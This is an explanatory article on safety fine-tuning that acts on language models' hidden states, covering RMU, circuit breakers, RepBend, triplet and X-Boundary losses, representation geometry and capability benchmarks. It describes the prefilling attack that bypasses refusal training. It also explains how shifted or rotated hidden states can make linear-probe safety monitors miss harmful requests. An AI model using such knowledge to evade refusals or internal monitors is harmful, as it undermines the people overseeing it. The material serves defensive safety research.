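# How safety training that reshapes a language model's internal representations affects its capabilities and the probes that read it

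## Hidden states and how their geometry is measured

Some safety methods train the numbers that a language model computes internally, as well as the text it produces. This training can change those numbers a lot while leaving the model's benchmark scores unchanged. The question is whether anything valuable is lost, such as abilities that the benchmarks don't cover or the ability to monitor the model from the inside.

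### Hidden states and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. Its layers then revise these vectors in sequence. The vector for a given token at a given layer is its hidden state, or representation. It contains d numbers, where d is the model's width and ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

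In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a running sum that passes through the model's layers. Each layer takes a linear projection of the sum as its input and adds its output back. The hidden state after layer 20 is therefore the token's original vector plus the outputs of the first twenty layers, and whatever an early layer adds stays unless a later one cancels it. Fine-tuning layer 10 thus changes the input of every later layer, even if their weights stay the same.

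The additive structure also limits which measurements are meaningful. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and every weight matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The 57th entry of a hidden state therefore has, in principle, no meaning of its own. Rotation does preserve geometry, which includes the lengths of hidden states, the angles and distances between them, and the overall shape of the cloud that many of them form.

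A 50-token text yields 1,600 hidden states in a 32-layer model, so researchers must first choose which ones to collect. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token's hidden state at the last layer, because that vector determines the model's prediction of the next token and draws on all the text before it. Other researchers pool the hidden states of every token at one middle layer. Figures computed in these two ways are not comparable, even for the same model.

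### Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of data for some particular purpose. Updating every weight is expensive, and researchers who work with open models often use a cheaper method from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. They freeze the original weight matrix W₀ and train a small correction beside it. For an input x, the layer then computes

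h = W₀x + (α/r)·BAx

where A has only r rows and B only r columns. The number r is the rank of the adapter, and α is a constant that sets how strongly the correction counts. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. Afterwards one can add the correction into W₀, and the merged model runs as fast as the old one.

A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 entries, or 0.8% of the matrix's 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues used such adapters to cut the number of trainable parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000.

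The rank of an adapter has little to do with the rank of the hidden states. For any input x, the product BAx lies in a space of at most r dimensions, so the adapter restricts how one matrix can change. It does not restrict how many directions the hidden states occupy, because the layer's output still includes W₀x and the corrections from many layers accumulate with non-linear steps in between. Adapters might still narrow the geometry, so *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a run with full fine-tuning on a model of about a billion parameters.

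### Linear probes and AUROC

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from hidden states, such as whether a request is harmful. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A linear probe has a weight vector w and a number b, and it scores a hidden state x as w·x + b. To score a whole text, one can average the scores of its tokens. Training uses hidden states from labelled examples and adjusts w and b until the scores separate the two classes as well as possible, without changing the language model.

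Probes are attractive as monitors because they read hidden states that the model already computes, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes, which were more elaborate than linear ones, performed about as well as a separate language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google DeepMind has since deployed such probes in Gemini, so damage to probes would affect a tool that companies use.

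High accuracy shows that a probe can decode the property from the hidden states, but not that the model uses that information to produce its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) draws this distinction between correlational and causal claims.

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of harmful texts the probe flags against the share of harmless texts it flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

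AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while a deployed monitor compares each score with a fixed threshold. Suppose a probe gives two harmful requests scores of 3 and 2 and two harmless ones scores of −1 and −2, and the monitor raises an alarm for any score above 0. If fine-tuning the model then lowers every score by 4, the harmful requests score −1 and −2 and the harmless ones −5 and −6. AUROC is still a perfect 1, but the monitor misses both harmful requests because their scores are now below the threshold.

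### The spectrum of a set of hidden states

Take n hidden states from one layer and stack them as the rows of a matrix H. Subtract the average hidden state from every row to get H̄. The covariance matrix is then

Σ = H̄ᵀH̄ / (n − 1)

a d-by-d table of how each pair of entries varies together. Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, which together make up its spectrum, are easier to interpret than its entries. Each is the variance of the cloud along one of d perpendicular directions, starting with the direction in which the cloud is longest. If all the hidden states lay on a line, only λ₁ would differ from zero. If the cloud were a perfect ball, all d eigenvalues would be equal.

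One could count the dimensions in use by counting the eigenvalues above zero, which gives the ordinary rank. This is a poor measure in practice, since a direction with a billionth of the variance counts as much as the longest one. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a continuous replacement. Divide each eigenvalue by the total to get its share of the variance, pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼλⱼ, and compute

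effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly they divide the total. The result lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and it doesn't change when the cloud is rotated or uniformly scaled.

The participation ratio does a similar job with a different formula:

participation ratio = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

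*Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) shows that both measures belong to the same family of entropies. They agree when all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal. Otherwise the participation ratio is smaller, because it squares the eigenvalues, which gives the large ones more weight.

If four directions have eigenvalues (1, 1, 1, 1), the effective rank and the participation ratio are both 4. If the eigenvalues are (7, 1, 1, 1), their shares of the total are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy of those shares is 0.940. The effective rank is then e^0.940, or 2.56, and the participation ratio is 10² / 52, or 1.92. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases.

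The gap grows when the spectrum has a long tail, as it does in language models. The last two rows below describe an invented cloud with half its variance in one direction and the other half spread evenly over many others.

| Spectrum | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 2.56 | 1.92 |
| Half in one direction, half over 1,000 others | 63.2 | 4.00 |
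| Half in one direction, half over 100 others | 20.0 | 3.96 |

Shrinking the tail from 1,000 small directions to 100 cuts the effective rank by two thirds but hardly changes the participation ratio. Liu and colleagues report both measures because the participation ratio alone could hide such a loss.

The shorter directions of a model's representations can matter a good deal. Li and colleagues kept only the ten longest directions in Pythia-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 0.838 to 0.225, roughly chance. When they instead removed only those ten directions, accuracy was 0.849.

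Neither measure identifies the shape of the data. Del Giudice gives the example of a three-dimensional ellipsoid that has an effective rank of exactly 2 but looks nothing like a flat disc. Both measures also come out too low when the sample is small relative to the width of the hidden states.

Papers often call effective rank RankMe, after *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), which used it to judge image models without labelled data. *RankMe* takes the shares from the singular values of the uncentred data matrix, while Li and colleagues use the same name for a version based on the covariance eigenvalues. The singular values of a centred matrix are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, and taking square roots flattens the spectrum. For eigenvalues (7, 1, 1, 1), this raises the effective rank from 2.56 to 3.58. Anyone comparing RankMe values across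 papers has to check which version each paper uses. Garrido and colleagues advise comparing only runs of the same training method, since rank is not the only thing that affects performance.

Liu and colleagues use the eigenvalue version of effective rank and divide it by d, so a perfectly even spread gives 1. They fine-tuned one family of open models in four successive stages (general, mathematical, coding and safety). Over the sequence, the score on the target tasks rose from 54.2 to 70.1, while the normalised effective rank fell from 0.74 to 0.58. The safety stage was ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, so the result is not direct evidence about methods that train hidden states.

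A third summary of the spectrum is its decay exponent, α, which measures how steeply the eigenvalues fall. In language models they roughly follow a power law, λᵢ ∝ i^(−α). With α = 1 the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and with α = 2 it is a hundredth, so a larger α means that fewer directions hold most of the variance. Li and colleagues note that α, unlike effective rank, does not change with the width of the model. For example, a spectrum with α = 1 has an effective rank of about 180 in a space of 1,000 dimensions and about 425 in a space of 4,000.

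### Anisotropy and centring

Anisotropy is the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions. The common measure is the average cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) averages the cosine similarity over 10,000 random pairs per layer and treats a value near 1 as severe anisotropy.

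Cosine similarity depends on where the origin is, which can make it a misleading measure of anisotropy. For example, the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) form six pairs, two opposite and four perpendicular, so their average cosine is −1/3. If we add (10, 10) to every point, all four lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, and every pairwise cosine exceeds 0.99. Measured by raw cosines, the set has gone from no anisotropy to almost the maximum. But the distances between the points and their covariance matrix haven't changed, and the matrix's two equal eigenvalues still give an effective rank of 2. Subtracting the mean before taking cosines removes the shift and restores the average of −1/3.

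Real models have such shifts. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) recounts a 2021 finding by Biś and colleagues that the vectors a model assigns to its vocabulary spread out almost evenly around their own centre. Researchers had thought these vectors crowd into a narrow cone, but Biś and colleagues found that the apparent cone comes mostly from a shift the vectors share. Something similar happens deeper in the network. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the average representations of different tokens in GPT-2 form a cloud whose centre lies 35 units from the origin at one end of the network and 379 at the other. At the last layer, the typical distance of a point from that centre is only 0.3 of the centre's distance from the origin, compared with 0.07 in the toy example, which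 therefore exaggerates the effect. Anisotropy also varies widely between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares six recent ones and finds about 60 times more anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B than in the next most anisotropic. A raw figure therefore means little without the same model's figure from before training.

If n centred vectors all have the same length, their average pairwise cosine is always −1/(n − 1), so it doesn't measure their shape. The average is −1/3 for four points in a cross, at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). It is also −1/3 for two points at (1, 0) and two at (−1, 0), though these lie on a line and have an effective rank of 1. Averaging the squared cosines distinguishes the two shapes, giving 1 for the line and 1/3 for the cross. Liu and colleagues use squared cosines of centred states to penalise hidden states for lining up.

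Moving every hidden state by the same vector m adds w·m to every score of a linear probe with weights w. This doesn't change effective rank, centred cosines or AUROC, but it can make a probe with a fixed threshold stop working.

### Comparing two sets of hidden states

The measures so far describe one cloud at a time. To ask how far training has moved a model's representations, one needs to compare two clouds that come from the same texts. The standard tool is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. It does not match vectors directly. For each model, one builds a table of how similar every text's hidden state is to every other text's, and CKA then measures how well the two tables agree. For centred matrices X and Y, with one row per text, the linear version is

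CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1, and one can read it as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) does, as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables.

CKA ignores rotation and uniform rescaling. This is sensible because rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match gives the same model for all practical purposes. CKA is sensitive to stretching in one direction. Doubling the horizontal coordinates of the four-point cross lowers its CKA with the original to 0.86, while any rotation of the cross scores exactly 1. Kornblith and colleagues argue against using a measure that ignores every invertible linear map, because it would give the same answer for any two representations at least as wide as the number of examples.

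Rotating the hidden states can break a probe even when CKA stays at 1. A probe that detects harm along the horizontal axis fails if training turns that axis to the vertical. A new probe trained on the rotated states would work as well as the old one did before the rotation.

### Contrastive learning

Some of the safety losses that act on hidden states borrow from contrastive learning, which trains a network to pull the representations of similar examples together and push those of dissimilar examples apart. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) traces the contrastive loss back to 1993. The loss often includes a margin, a distance beyond which a dissimilar pair no longer contributes to it. The triplet version takes an anchor, a similar example and a dissimilar one, and falls to zero once the anchor is closer to the similar example than to the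 dissimilar one by at least the margin. In SimCLR, a method for images, the similar pair is two altered copies of one picture, such as a crop and a recoloured version, and other pictures serve as the dissimilar examples. Without the push, a network could minimise the loss by mapping every input to the same point. Even with it, the hidden states can end up in far fewer dimensions than they have available (dimensional collapse), or all the members of one class can land on nearly the same point (class collapse).

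## Safety training that acts on hidden states

Representation reshaping is fine-tuning with a loss on a model's hidden states instead of its output text. Most safety training works on the text, teaching the model to write refusals to harmful requests. A simple attack called prefilling gets around this. The attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 12.4% of harmful requests when asked plainly and 84.9% under prefilling. They concluded that refusal training leaves intact the hidden states that lead to harmful answers, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach them.

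The five methods below change a model's hidden states. Each uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one in training, and both process the same texts. For a harmless text, let s be the hidden state in the frozen copy and s′ the hidden state in the trained copy. For a harmful text, the corresponding states are h and h′. Every method has a loss term that moves h′ somewhere new and a retain loss that keeps s′ near s. The methods differ in where they move h′ and in whether anything keeps h′ and s′ apart. Most of the experiments used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

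### RMU

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, to make models forget dangerous knowledge, for example in biology and cybersecurity. Before training, one draws a random vector u of length 1 and picks a constant c. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the loss as

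L = ‖h′ − c·u‖² + α‖s′ − s‖²

averaged over the training texts. The first term pulls harmful states towards the point c·u, and the second is the retain loss, with weight α. In their own runs, Dang and colleagues set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200, and took the harmless text from Wikipedia. At these settings a harmful state at the origin adds 42 to the loss, while a harmless state that drifts by only 0.1 adds 12.

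The target is the same for every token of every harmful text. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) specifies that the entries of u are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so none is negative and the possible directions are close together. In a space of thousands of dimensions, any vector drawn this way lies about 30 degrees from the vector whose entries are all 1, and two independent draws have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

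A model that minimized this loss would represent all harmful text at a single point, which is complete class collapse. Dang and colleagues assume something close to this in their analysis, where each harmful token's state equals c·u plus a small random error. The later layers then receive almost the same input whatever the harmful text is about, so they have little information for predicting a sensible next token. In Zephyr-7B, an open model, RMU lowered the scores of the model's preferred next tokens and cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology from 63.7% to 28.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The same collapse hampers attackers who use gradients to search for a string of tokens that unlocks the answer. If swapping a token barely changes the hidden state, the gradient carries little information about which swap would help.

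Effective rank can fail to detect this collapse because it does not change under uniform scaling. Dang and colleagues assume that the random error is equally large in every direction. The covariance eigenvalues of the harmful states are then all equal, so the class has the highest possible effective rank even though it has shrunk almost to a point. The total variance would reveal the collapse, as would the average raw cosine, which would be close to 1.

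The constant c has to suit the layer. Dang and colleagues found that at layers 3 to 10, harmful states started out shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. From layer 11 onwards, they were already longer than 6.5, their length did not change, and the loss failed to converge. Adaptive RMU addresses this by replacing c with β‖h‖, so that the target is always β times as long as the original state. The reported results use β = 5, so the method is designed to make harmful states five times as long. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still uses both the fixed and adaptive versions as baselines.

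*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for overwriting everything a hidden state contains, because dangerous and harmless knowledge can share directions and RMU doesn't distinguish between them. A variant in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* preserves more of the geometry by using the original state plus a random vector as its target. Different texts therefore keep different targets, and the loss no longer pushes their hidden states together.

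### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues extended the idea from dangerous knowledge to harmful answers in general, under the name circuit breakers. They dropped the random target and trained h′ to be perpendicular to h. At step t of a run planned for T steps, the loss is

L = c_h·ReLU(cos(h, h′)) + c_r·‖s′ − s‖

with weights c_h = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = α·t/2T. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The first term therefore falls to zero when h′ is at right angles to h, and it stays there if the angle grows further.

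*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) restates this loss with the squared distance ‖s′ − s‖² as its retain term. The plain distance in the original pulls a harmless state back equally hard however far it has moved, while the squared distance barely pulls on a state that has moved slightly.

For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues set α to 10 and trained for 150 steps. Over the run, the weight of the loss on harmful states falls from 10 to 5, and the weight of the retain loss rises from 0 to 5. Because the retain loss has little weight in the first steps, training disrupts harmless states early and repairs them later. The loss on harmful states applies at layers 10 and 20, with low-rank adapters in every layer up to 20. A run takes 20 minutes on one GPU, and Zou and colleagues report a drop of less than 1% on their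 capability tests.

Being perpendicular to h is a weak requirement. If hidden states have 4,096 entries, the directions perpendicular to h span 4,095 dimensions, and the loss is the same for all of them. Training can therefore move the hidden states of two harmful texts to the same place or to unrelated places, and either can end up among the harmless states.

The loss doesn't control the length of hidden states either, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. Zou and colleagues observed that hidden states often become much longer once circuit breaking sets in. When they gave their models the opening of a set of bomb-making instructions, the hidden states already differed from those of the original models while the opening was still being processed. Lengths rose sharply at layer 20 but not much at layer 10. When they disguised the key word in a similar opening about drugs, Mistral-7B's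 circuit breaker took effect only during generation, and the states in later layers again grew much longer.

The hidden states may grow longer because layers only add to the residual stream. The adapters can then make h′ nearly perpendicular to the original state h in two ways. They can cancel h, which requires a different correction for each text, or they can add one very long vector in an unrelated direction, so that h becomes a small part of the total. Adding a perpendicular vector ten times as long as h lowers the cosine between h and h′ to about 0.1, whatever the text. The second way looks easier to learn, and it would make the states longer. This is only a conjecture from the formula, as the paper reports the growth without tracing its cause. If it is right, the longer state still contains the original one.

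### What the retain loss protects

The retain loss protects only what resembles the texts in its training set, so the choice of those texts matters as much as the formula. Zou and colleagues used ordinary instructional conversations from a dataset called UltraChat, together with XSTest, a set of near-boundary requests written to expose over-refusal. (XSTest is therefore a weak test of their models, which trained on it.)

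When a model that already refuses harmful requests reads one, its hidden states may reflect the coming refusal, and disrupting them would damage a safeguard. To avoid this in Llama-3, Zou and colleagues added refusals of harmful requests to the retain set, so that training would preserve those states. They also removed the requests from part of the harmful set, leaving only the harmful answers, so that the model would enter the states they wanted to change. Removing the requests cut the average success rate of attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving the refusals out of the retain set reduced it further, to 0.6%, but lowered the model's score on a conversation benchmark.

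The choice of loss for harmful states also affects this balance. With the RMU loss, Llama-3 failed to converge. Mistral-7B converged, and attacks on it succeeded less often than with the cosine loss (2.8% against 7.0%), but its conversation score was lower (7.1 against 7.5 out of 10). Dang and colleagues found that RMU breaks down at later layers, which may explain the failure on Llama-3, since Zou and colleagues were training layers 10 and 20.

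### A circuit-breaker step in numbers

Suppose hidden states have only two entries and training can move them directly. Training has so far moved the harmful state from h = (5, 0) to h′ = (4, 3), and the harmless state has drifted from s = (3, 4) to s′ = (3.3, 4.4). The example starts partway through training because the cosine between h and h′ is at its maximum when h′ = h, so its gradient there is zero.

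The cosine between h and h′ is 0.8. Its gradient with respect to h′ is

(h/‖h‖ − 0.8·h′/‖h′‖) / ‖h′‖ = (0.072, −0.096)

and a step of size 10 against this gradient moves h′ to (3.28, 3.96). The cosine drops to 0.64. The length of h′ rises from 5 to 5.14, because the gradient of the cosine is always perpendicular to h′ and a sideways step makes a vector longer.

For the harmless state, the gradient of the squared retain loss is 2(s′ − s) = (0.6, 0.8). A gradient descent step of size 0.25 moves s′ to (3.15, 4.20), which halves the drift from 0.5 to 0.25.

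Both terms have improved, but the step has also reduced the distance between the harmful and harmless states from 1.57 to 0.27, so they now nearly coincide. This is far more likely in two dimensions than in 4,096, since a plane has only two directions perpendicular to h. Still, the loss would not prevent it, because no term compares h′ with s′.

### RepBend

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, replaced the cosine with ordinary distance and added two terms. Their method, RepBend, minimises

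L = ½‖s′ − s‖ − α‖h′ − h‖ − β·C + γ·KL

The first term is the retain loss and the second rewards distance from the original harmful state. C is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of new states for harmful requests, so the third term rewards states that point the same way. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities on harmless text have moved from the original model's. The KL term constrains the output directly, unlike RMU and circuit breakers. α is 0.5, β is 0.1 and γ is 0.3. The retain loss covers every layer, and the distance term covers layer 20 to the last.

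The average C includes harmful requests followed by either refusals or harmful answers. The refusals are also in the retain set, so their states have to stay roughly where they were. The states of harmful answers can therefore align with those of refusals more easily than the reverse. This gives RepBend a preferred direction for harmful states, which circuit breakers lack. Yousefpour and colleagues describe this direction as refusal-like.

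RepBend's distance term has no minimum. A harmful state that has moved 10 units contributes −5 to the loss, and one that has moved 1,000 units contributes −500. The push also never weakens, because the gradient of a distance has the same size near and far. Circuit breakers, by contrast, stop pushing a harmful state once it is at a right angle to its original direction. RepBend's other terms can't balance the distance term for long. The clustering term can never contribute less than −0.1. Each unit of harmless drift adds 0.5 to the loss and each extra unit of harmful distance subtracts 0.5, so any update that moves harmful states further than harmless ones lowers the sum of the drift and distance terms.

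Simko and colleagues warn that the loss can diverge to negative infinity unless training stops at the right moment. Yousefpour and colleagues tried stopping after 150, 300, 450 and 600 steps, and chose 300 for Mistral-7B and 450 for Llama-3. They acknowledge that the method is sometimes sensitive to its settings, especially the weights of the loss terms.

Yousefpour and colleagues ran 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts through Llama-3 before and after RepBend training. The average distance between the hidden states of the two groups increased, particularly in the later layers, even though no term in RepBend's loss compares harmful states with harmless ones. When they forced the trained model to begin a harmful answer, it continued with random tokens at low confidence.

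### The triplet loss

Simko and colleagues listed four properties that hidden states should have after safety training, then wrote a loss function to produce all four.

1. New harmless states stay close to the original ones, so that the model behaves as before on harmless text.
2. New harmful states are far from the original ones, since the old positions would still lead to harmful answers.
3. New harmful states are far from new harmless states, so that the model can tell them apart.
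4. New harmful states are close to one another, so that the model gives uniform replies such as refusals instead of detailed answers.

In their comparison, circuit breakers have the first two properties and RepBend has all but the third. The comparison describes what the losses contain, but a model can end up with a property that its loss doesn't include, as RepBend's measured distances show.

The new loss is a pair of triplets. Let p be the average of the new harmful states in a batch, and let d₁ to d₄ be any measures of distance. Then

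L = a·ReLU(d₁(s, s′) − d₂(s′, p) + m_s) + b·ReLU(d₃(h′, p) − d₄(h′, h) + m_h)

The first half of the loss takes the new harmless state as its anchor and pulls it toward its original position and away from the harmful average. The second half takes the new harmful state as its anchor and pulls it toward the harmful average and away from its original position. The margins are m_s and m_h. Simko and colleagues measure all distances with a mixture of Euclidean and cosine distance, and add a KL term on harmless text, as RepBend does.

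Circuit breakers are the special case in which two of the distances are always zero. Let d₁ be the squared distance, set d₂, d₃ and m_s to zero, let d₄ be the cosine distance 1 − cos(h′, h), and set m_h to 1. The second half becomes

ReLU(0 − (1 − cos(h′, h)) + 1) = ReLU(cos(h′, h))

and the first half becomes ‖s′ − s‖². Together these are the circuit-breaker loss with its squared retain term.

We get RepBend by using Euclidean distances for d₁ and d₄, setting d₂ and m_s to zero, and using the cosine distance to p for d₃. We also make m_h so large that the expression inside the ReLU never becomes negative. The ReLU then does nothing, and the margin is a constant with no effect on training. This leaves the retain loss, a reward for distance from h, and a reward for pointing in the same direction as p.

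RepBend's clustering term uses the cosines between pairs of harmful states, but aligning the states with each other also aligns them with their average. Suppose n harmful states are scaled to length 1, and let p be the average of the scaled states and ℓ its length. The average cosine between pairs is (nℓ² − 1)/(n − 1), and the average cosine between a state and p is ℓ. For a fixed number of states, both rise as ℓ rises, though their values can differ. With 16 states and ℓ = 0.5, they are 0.2 and 0.5. The derivation leaves out RepBend's KL term.

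RepBend's divergence can be seen as the result of an infinite margin. With a finite margin, the loss stops pushing the states apart once they are far enough apart, so training can run longer without the loss diverging. Simko and colleagues trained for 1,100 steps, with margins of 500 for harmless states and 1,500 for harmful ones.

### A triplet step in numbers

This example uses the same two states as before, h′ = (4, 3) and s′ = (3.3, 4.4), with original positions h = (5, 0) and s = (3, 4). We assume the harmful states in the batch average p = (9, 3) and treat p as fixed for this step. Distances are Euclidean, with margins m_h = 1 and m_s = 6.

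The harmful state is 5 away from p and 3.16 away from h, so its loss is 5 − 3.16 + 1 = 2.84. A gradient step of size 1 moves it towards p and away from h, to (4.68, 3.95), where the loss is 1.46.

The harmless state is 0.5 away from s and 5.87 away from p, so its loss is 0.5 − 5.87 + 6 = 0.63. A step of size 0.25 takes it to (2.91, 4.26), where the loss is 0.05. Its drift from s has fallen from 0.5 to 0.28, about as much as in the circuit-breaker step, but this time the gap between the harmful and harmless states has grown from 1.57 to 1.80. The result depends on where p is. If the other harmful states had gathered near s, the second half of the loss would have pulled h′ there too, and the first half would have had to push the two groups apart.

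The triplet loss anchors harmless states less firmly than an ordinary retain loss does. If a harmless state moves one unit from s directly away from p, its distances from s and p both grow by one unit. The difference between them doesn't change, so with Euclidean distances the loss doesn't increase. RMU, circuit breakers and RepBend would all penalise this move. In the triplet method, the cosine part of the distance and the KL term have to limit this drift, and the KL term acts only on the output.

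The evidence that separation itself helps is thin. A version that Simko and colleagues trained without d₂, the term that keeps harmless states away from p, resisted attacks about as well as the full version. One would expect separation to matter most for requests near the boundary between harmful and harmless, but the five standard benchmarks they used to test capabilities don't target such requests.

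Another version was trained on harder examples. A small module was inserted at a random layer and trained to make the model produce harmful answers, and the resulting hidden states made up 30% of the harmful data. Training this version takes up to 12 hours on one GPU.

### X-Boundary

In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already worked on separating harmful from harmless states, with a focus on near-boundary requests. One of their examples is a question about how methamphetamine harms the body, which is harmless but shares its topic with requests for a recipe. In their plots, the states of many such requests lie among those of harmful requests, so training that disrupts the harmful states also disrupts the nearby harmless ones.

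X-Boundary keeps both terms of the circuit-breaker loss and adds a third:

L = c_r·‖s′ − s‖ + c_e·ReLU(cos(h′, h)) + c_s·ReLU(cos(r′, b))

Here r′ is the trained model's state for a refusal of a harmful request, and b is the original model's state for a near-boundary request with a helpful answer. The new term pushes r′ to be perpendicular to b. Lu and colleagues move the refusals instead of the harmful states because they reason that most harmful states end up near the refusals anyway, since the second term drives them out of their old positions and the retain loss keeps the refusals available. Moving the refusals away from near-boundary requests should then move the harmful states too. This doesn't always happen. In a reasoning model, X-Boundary turned dangerous reasoning into gibberish instead of a refusal.

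The new term also conflicts with the retain loss, which also applies to refusals. Suppose a refusal state has length 10 and a cosine of 0.5 with b. The nearest state perpendicular to b is 5 units away, so the refusal state can't both stay in place and become perpendicular to b, and it has to end up somewhere in between. The loss weights change during training, as they do for circuit breakers. For Llama-3, c_r rises from 0 to 6 while c_e and c_s fall from 10 to 4.

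The retain set also protects near-boundary requests, because it includes between 50 and 500 of them with helpful answers, depending on the model. These examples were not enough on their own, since training on 500 of them without the new term left attacks almost as successful as before. Lu and colleagues also measured the angles and found that adding near-boundary examples to the retain set brought the trained states for such requests closer to their original directions. The new term brought them closer still and widened their angle to the refusals.

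X-Boundary also argues that its method speeds up training because it produces tighter clusters. The loss reached a preset threshold about 26% sooner on Llama-3 and 18% sooner on Qwen2.5-7B, but the link to clustering is loose because none of the loss's three terms directly pulls harmful states together.

### The five losses compared

The table describes the losses and training sets as designed. Trained models can deviate from the design, as the growth in length after circuit breaking shows.

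| Method | Where harmful states go | Does the loss cluster them? | Are near-boundary requests protected? | What anchors harmless states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | To one random point, c·u | Yes, to a single point | No | Squared distance from the original states |
| Circuit breakers | Anywhere perpendicular to the original state | No | Only through examples in the retain set | Distance from the original states |
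| RepBend | As far as possible from the original state, in a refusal-like direction | Yes, in direction but not in length | No specific term | Distance from the original states, and KL on the output |
| Triplet | Towards the average of the new harmful states | Yes | Only through the general separation of harmless from harmful states | Distance from the original states relative to distance from the harmful average, and KL on the output |
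| X-Boundary | Perpendicular to the original state, mostly near refusals | Not directly | Yes, through the retain set and a separate term | Distance from the original states |

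## The case that the cost to capability is small

Zou and colleagues presented circuit breakers as a way to avoid a trade-off that most researchers had accepted, in which making a model harder to attack also makes it less useful. Adversarial training, which trains a model against known attacks, usually reduces capability more as it increases robustness. Zou and colleagues argued that the hidden states behind a harmful answer don't depend on which attack produced it, so a method that disrupts those states doesn't need to anticipate attacks and can leave the rest of the model alone.

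Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, make a similar case for a newer method. They train a model to make its hidden states for harmful prompts less similar to those of a second model, as measured by CKA, while other loss terms limit changes on harmless text. Attacks developed on other models then mostly fail, with their success rate on Mistral-7B falling from 36% to about 1%. Across five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0 to 1.5 points. They conclude that the structure they disrupt is "narrow rather than globally entangled" with the model's other abilities.

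### The circuit breakers evaluation

Zou and colleagues ran seven tests on two models before and after training. One, MT-Bench, is a set of 80 two-turn conversations that another language model grades out of 10. The other six are scored in percent and cover academic knowledge (MMLU), science questions (ARC-c), plausible endings to short scenes (HellaSwag), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), ambiguous pronouns (Winogrande) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

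| Test | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| MMLU | 59.1 | 58.9 | 65.6 | 65.0 |
| ARC-c | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.0 | 61.4 |
| HellaSwag | 84.8 | 82.6 | 78.6 | 76.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 66.8 | 67.0 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| Winogrande | 76.8 | 77.4 | 75.9 | 76.7 |
| GSM8K | 42.9 | 44.1 | 78.6 | 78.5 |
| Average of the six percentage scores | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |

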